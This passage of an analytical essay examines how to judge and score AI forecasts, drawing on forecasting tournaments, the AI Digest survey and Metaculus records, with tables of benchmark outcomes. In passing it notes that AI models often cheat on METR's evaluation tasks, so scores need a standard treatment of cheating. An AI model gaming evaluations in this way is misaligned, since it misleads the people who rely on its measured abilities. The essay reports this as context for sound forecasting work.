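| True probability | Expected score of an honest forecast, no errors | With 5% of rulings wrong | Best number to publish |
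|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.178 | 77% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.178 | 23% |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.088 | 9.5% |

Errors in resolving claims do the most damage to forecasts of rare events. If a milestone has a true chance of 5% but errors raise its recorded rate to 9.5%, an author who says 10% will on average score better than one who says 5%. Collecting more claims won't correct this ranking and will make it look more certain.

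Judges may also be biased in one direction. A judge who counts a tenth of all failed predictions as close enough to correct will record successes for 28% of the claims that deserve a 20% probability, and for 14.5% of those that deserve 5%. This makes authors who were too bullish about AI look more accurate than they were.

### Choosing a judge

Forecasters know best what they meant, but they have an interest in the result. If a forecaster gives ten claims an 80% chance each, and eight come true and two fail, the Brier score is 0.16. If the forecaster then finds a reason to annul one of the failures, the score improves to 0.11. Cotra asked two AI models for their opinions of her ten tasks, which readers can compare with her verdicts, though she had the final say.

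The judges on an independent panel have no stake in the result, and Marcus and Brundage chose such a panel for their bet. If three judges each make independent mistakes 5% of the time, their majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. The work is manageable for a short list of claims. The expert who checked rulings for Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so thirty claims would take each judge about six and a half hours. AI claims that require someone to watch a film or play a game would take longer.

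Prediction markets and forecasting platforms have written rules, and people with no stake in the author's reputation decide the outcome. Disputes can still happen, and Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. The market's question also has to match the author's claim. If a market is about whether any AI scores above 90% on a test, and the claim is about the standard version of that test, someone has to compare the wording before using the market to settle the claim.

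AI judges are much cheaper. Bosse and colleagues had three AI agents settle 1,499 questions. A fourth agent, based on a different model, handled cases where the three disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the rulings and found four errors, from which Bosse and colleagues estimated an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). One error was a wrong yes, one was a wrong no, and the other two were questions the system should have annulled. The three main agents would not have annulled any questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source.

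Their rulings also show why extra judges don't always help. All three agents used the same model, and two had the same instructions. Those two disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third on about 100. Judges that use the same model share many mistakes, so the 0.7% above is too optimistic for them.

The 4.9% may be too low for lists of AI predictions, because Bosse and colleagues filtered their questions for clarity and most concerned policy, markets, courts and world events. Whether something counts as "a decent visual novel" is harder to judge than what a court decided. AI judges seem most useful for finding evidence and flagging disputed cases for people to decide.

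Any of these judges may depend on figures from an organisation that isn't fully independent either. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post about it. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. It tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

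### The letter and the spirit

People who favour strict wording want two strangers judging the same claim to reach the same ruling. They also point out that forecasters can allow for a test's oddities when they choose their probabilities, but not for a judge's later view of what the claim was really about. People who appeal to the spirit of a claim tend to be those who lost on the wording.

The opposing case is that a benchmark is only a proxy for something people care about, and the two can differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, he finds that AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. For OpenAI, the extrapolated horizon is about nine hours, so a claim that AI can reliably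 do a day's work would be true by the benchmark but false by the data on real work. Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to a task, and specialists may be up to ten times faster.

Judges should score a prediction by its exact wording wherever that settles the result, because otherwise they can choose the score after seeing what happened. A judge who thinks the result misses the point of the prediction can say so beside the score. Cotra's "beaten in spirit" is a useful remark of this kind, but half credit, as in the State of AI Report, combines the two judgments into one grade, and readers can't separate them. When the wording doesn't settle the result, the judge has to consider the prediction's spirit, which is much fairer if everyone knows in advance who the judge will be.

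### Fixing the rule in January

A usable rule for the time horizon might be "the highest 50% estimate on METR's website on 31 January 2027, for a model released by 31 December 2026, using METR's newest tasks and its standard treatment of cheating." The author would also name a judge and say what happens if METR publishes no reliable figure.

When that fallback applies, it would be better for the named judge to decide which side of 24 hours is more likely, using all the evidence available on the chosen date. Suppose instead that a METR report of "at least 30 hours" counted as proof that the horizon passed 24, while a report of only "at least 16" annulled the question. An unreliable measurement could then settle the claim as a success but never as a failure, which is the same fault as early-resolution bias.

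A rule fixed in January lets forecasters include the chance of an odd ruling in their probabilities, and it stops graders from picking whichever of METR's three figures suits them. It can't cover every case, and few people would have thought to write a rule about cheating before models cheated so often.

Where no rule settles a disputed claim, a grader can publish the score under both rulings. Changing the outcome of an 80% or 20% claim moves its Brier score by 0.60. One disputed claim, such as Cotra's about a mathematics paper, therefore moves the average by 0.06 on a list of ten and by 0.02 on a list of thirty. If two authors' scores are closer than that, the disputed ruling may decide who ranks first.

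## Whether the resolved claims tell us anything about the open ones

Once a judge has ruled on the claims that are due, readers want to know how far to trust the author on the rest. An author who predicted last year's benchmark scores well may also give AI a 10% chance of automating AI research this year and a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2030. The good record makes those estimates more believable only if skill at short-term predictions carries over to longer-term ones.

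There is a reasonable case that the resolved claims are evidence about the open ones. Checking how often similar things have happened and keeping probabilities consistent with one another should help with almost any question. People who consult superforecasters rely on this when they trust someone on new subjects because of a strong record in earlier contests.

The opposing case is that resolved claims are not representative of the open ones. They fall due sooner, are easier to measure, and in AI many of them concern benchmarks. Karger and colleagues had this difficulty in mind when they proposed reciprocal scoring, describing existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

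### A tournament with near and distant questions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some due within a few years and others about risks up to 2100. The institute says they worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to give arguments that improved others' accuracy. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

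The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. If one side had done much better on the short-term questions, outsiders would have had some reason to prefer its view of the long-term ones.

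Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions (22%) that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

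Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. That supports the idea that some forecasting ability carries over to new subjects. It doesn't show that a past record is the best way to find that ability, because the experts did just as well without being chosen for their accuracy. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so a reader would have gained much more by combining several people's forecasts than by working out which group to trust.

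Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The first rule did at least as well as a typical superforecaster on the resolved questions, but that record doesn't make it a useful guide to whether AI will transform the economy by 2040, because it would give the same answer whatever the evidence.

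### What the two groups expected of AI

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI achieved. MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
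|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The four results aren't independent, since all of them depend on how quickly AI models improved after 2022. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to one. If the four results together carry only as much information as one question, the evidence favours the experts by about 2.8 to one. The right figure is somewhere in between, and it only concerns who better judged how quickly AI would improve.

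The Olympiad result may also be in the table because of early-resolution bias. The question seems to have asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could resolve in 2025 only because AI succeeded. Leaving it out raises the averages to 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts, which doesn't change the comparison.

On climate technology, by contrast, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with medians of 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate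 on climate technology.

Some of the experts' success on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect a lot from new technology. But the AI results are a better guide to an open AI claim than the overall tie is, because the tie averages errors in opposite directions.

### Accurate forecasters and long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

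A measured correlation near zero does not rule out a moderate link between skill and views on risk. If all 169 people entered the calculation, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero would be about ±0.15. Luck also affects anyone's score on 38 questions, which pulls the measured correlation towards zero. If the risk estimates contain no noise, the measured correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the accuracy score's reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, at the edge of what the study could detect.

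Even a precise result would not show whether accurate short-run forecasters are also more accurate about the long run, because the study compared people's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, and nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are right. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold the same range of views, a reader can't use accuracy to choose between the views, but the accurate forecasters might still turn out to have better reasons or smaller errors.

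The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, when the Institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a chance of about 1%, and experts 9%. As with any rare milestone, the evidence would be lopsided: if he says so, that would strongly favour the experts, but if he doesn't, that would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters.

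A more direct approach is to look for near-term questions that bear on disagreements about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people in two groups, which put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe before 2100 at 20% and 0.12%. Together they searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most.

The first group puts the odds of catastrophe at one to four, and the sceptics put them at about one to 832. To move the sceptics to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A benchmark score seems unlikely to come close to that, since fast progress on benchmarks is compatible with either future.

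### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 focused on AI and had a much shorter horizon. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and that respondents could skip any question. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, which gave late entrants a considerable advantage. For example, o3's reported FrontierMath score of 24% was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

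The 421 respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI reports that three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety, but we can learn little from the survey about how other groups would have done.

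| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting figure in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Outcome compared with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Above |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Below |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Above |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Above |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | Above |
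| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Above |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | Below |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median. By the sign test, luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven 45% of the time, so the split is no evidence of a general tendency to underestimate AI. The errors varied widely in size. Revenue was nearly double the forecast, while the errors on RE-Bench and FrontierMath were tiny.

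How far those misses apply to next year's claims depends on what caused them. The two largest underestimates, for revenue and Cybench, both began from a starting figure that was too low. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median forecast implied a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, halving the miss from 20 points to 10.

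Epoch AI suggests another reason for the Cybench result. Many respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, because the scores would attract scrutiny. That was a mistake about companies' behaviour, and correcting it wouldn't imply faster progress in mathematics or robotics.

Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks did contain it (using the earlier OSWorld figure), compared with about 65% for revenue and public concern. Respondents were well calibrated about benchmarks but overconfident about AI's effects on the world. Only two questions covered those effects, but they are closer to what most readers care about.

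Forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings were also unimpressive. Three of these questions resolved, all yes, after median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65%. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The 30% forecast was for the rating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents had doubted that AI could invent a truly new threat, but they underestimated how much it could help people with only basic training.

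### Early and late timelines

The survey's results on the five benchmarks do little to settle the dispute over when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected it by 2030 had an average score of −0.014, while those who expected it later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. The difference is trivial on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2, and it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.39).

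People with earlier timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people with later ones. But some people with later timelines also expect scores to rise quickly, and doubt that high scores will translate into human-level ability. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, who differ greatly on timelines largely because they disagree about what benchmarks measure. No benchmark result could settle that disagreement, though measurements of how useful AI is in real work might.

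The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the median respondent expected human-level AI in 2030 and was about right on benchmarks. It says this would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for that date. The caveat is fair, because people with later timelines forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would suggest that the world is on track for their dates too.

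Some of the group's own staff ranked high on the leaderboard. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came eighth among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. These ranks cover only staff who agreed to publish their names, and those who expected to do well may have been more likely to agree. Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst relative to other people on RE-Bench, where they had expected faster progress.

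Their results are a good reason to take their next benchmark forecasts seriously, but a weaker reason to believe in the rapid takeoff that *AI 2027* describes. No question in the 2025 survey tested how much automated research speeds up AI, so a forecaster could do very well on it and still be badly wrong about the takeoff.

### Older records on Metaculus

In 2023, an analysis claimed that Metaculus's AI forecasts were close to chance, based on a Brier score of 0.237 on a selection of yes-or-no questions. Metaculus replied that the score on all 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions was 0.207, and that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would score worse than that nearly a quarter of the time. On 88 questions about quantities and dates, the crowd's average error score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

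Metaculus had the stronger argument, but the dispute shows that a record can look quite different depending on which resolved questions a grader includes. Metaculus itself warned that a good record on AI questions doesn't guarantee that any specific AI forecast will be right.

The record is more useful when broken down by subject. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress across 69 resolved questions. But forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though that result was consistent with no bias. Prieto doubted that all the measures were relevant, since some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers used mostly for scientific simulations.

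Forecasters in the later 2022 tournament also underestimated benchmarks. In the 2025 survey, that underestimation was much less consistent, and the largest miss was on an economic question, in the opposite direction from Prieto's. Someone who had trimmed their economic forecasts because of the older record would have made their revenue forecast worse. The forecasters and questions differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but a bias found in one period is only a rough guide to the next.

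### Accuracy over longer horizons

If forecasts quickly lost accuracy at longer horizons, a short-term record would be weak evidence about claims due in ten years. Older evidence suggests they may not. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, studied predictions by staff at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, about the results of their grants. Staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. Predictions with longer horizons were about as accurate as those with shorter ones. Prieto also found no link between horizon and accuracy in the Metaculus tournament, where the comparison was mainly between horizons of less than one year and about two years.

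Prieto explains the grant predictions by saying that people choose different questions for different horizons. Staff may have avoided distant questions that seemed hopelessly uncertain. Because Brier scores are better on unlikely events than on contested ones, good scores on distant questions don't show that the distant future is easy to predict.

Other records differ on whether accuracy falls as people forecast further ahead. Prieto notes that it did in the Good Judgment Project, an earlier series of forecasting contests, and less clearly on Metaculus, but that accuracy rose on the website PredictionBook. The fair test is for the same people to forecast the same kind of quantity at several time horizons.

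The scored grant predictions weren't a random sample either. Another 487 were overdue, mainly because staff waited until a grant came up for renewal before scoring them. Only 13% of all the predictions had horizons of four years or more, so we could learn little about claims due in 2040 even from a perfect sample.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel that answers questions about both near-term and distant AI developments. In one survey, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panel members forecast METR's time horizon in the near term and the arrival of AGI. Another survey covered a difficult coding benchmark, on which the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030. The institute wants to identify the people who prove most accurate on such questions and see what they believe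 about other topics, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. As in the 2022 tournament, this will show what accurate forecasters believe about those topics well before anyone knows whether they are right.

### Which open claims a resolved claim can inform

A resolved claim is evidence about an open one to the extent that both depend on the same unknown, such as the speed of AI progress. Suppose a reader thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. If a claim that had a 75% chance under fast progress and a 25% chance under slow progress comes true, the reader should raise the probability of fast progress from 50% to 75%. The more an open claim's probability differs between fast and slow progress, the more the reader should revise that probability.

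| Open claim | Chance if progress is fast | Chance if slow | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher score on the same test next year | 85% | 25% | 55% | 70% |
| A related task in real work | 60% | 30% | 45% | 52.5% |
| AI outdoes the best experts in every field within two years | 12% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| A law on AI passes, for reasons unrelated to its progress | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

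The first row is the best case because the open claim is about the same quantity as the resolved one, at a later date. The time horizon METR measures in March is good evidence about the one it measures in December, as long as it uses the same method. Benchmarks with a maximum score are less helpful once AI gets close to it, because a score of 95% has little room to rise even if AI keeps improving.

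Two claims about different quantities can still depend on the same mechanism. Organising a birthday party involves a lot of booking and messaging on websites, so OSWorld scores should be some evidence of whether AI can do it. They are weaker evidence for a wedding, which takes months of planning and many decisions about what the couple would like. Epoch AI similarly points out that RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

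Claims about catastrophe, unemployment or public opinion depend mostly on things that benchmark scores don't measure, such as how companies deploy AI and how governments react. An author's excellent record of predicting benchmark scores should hardly change a reader's confidence in their predictions about these outcomes. A record of predicting company behaviour or public opinion would be more relevant, even if it were shorter.

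Readers also need to know whether the author has already taken the results into account. If AI beat an author's forecasts last year and the author raised this year's numbers in response, raising them again counts the same evidence twice. Correcting for old errors can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Cotra was too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025, so a reader might have lowered her 2026 time-horizon forecast, but by March she thought that forecast was already too low.
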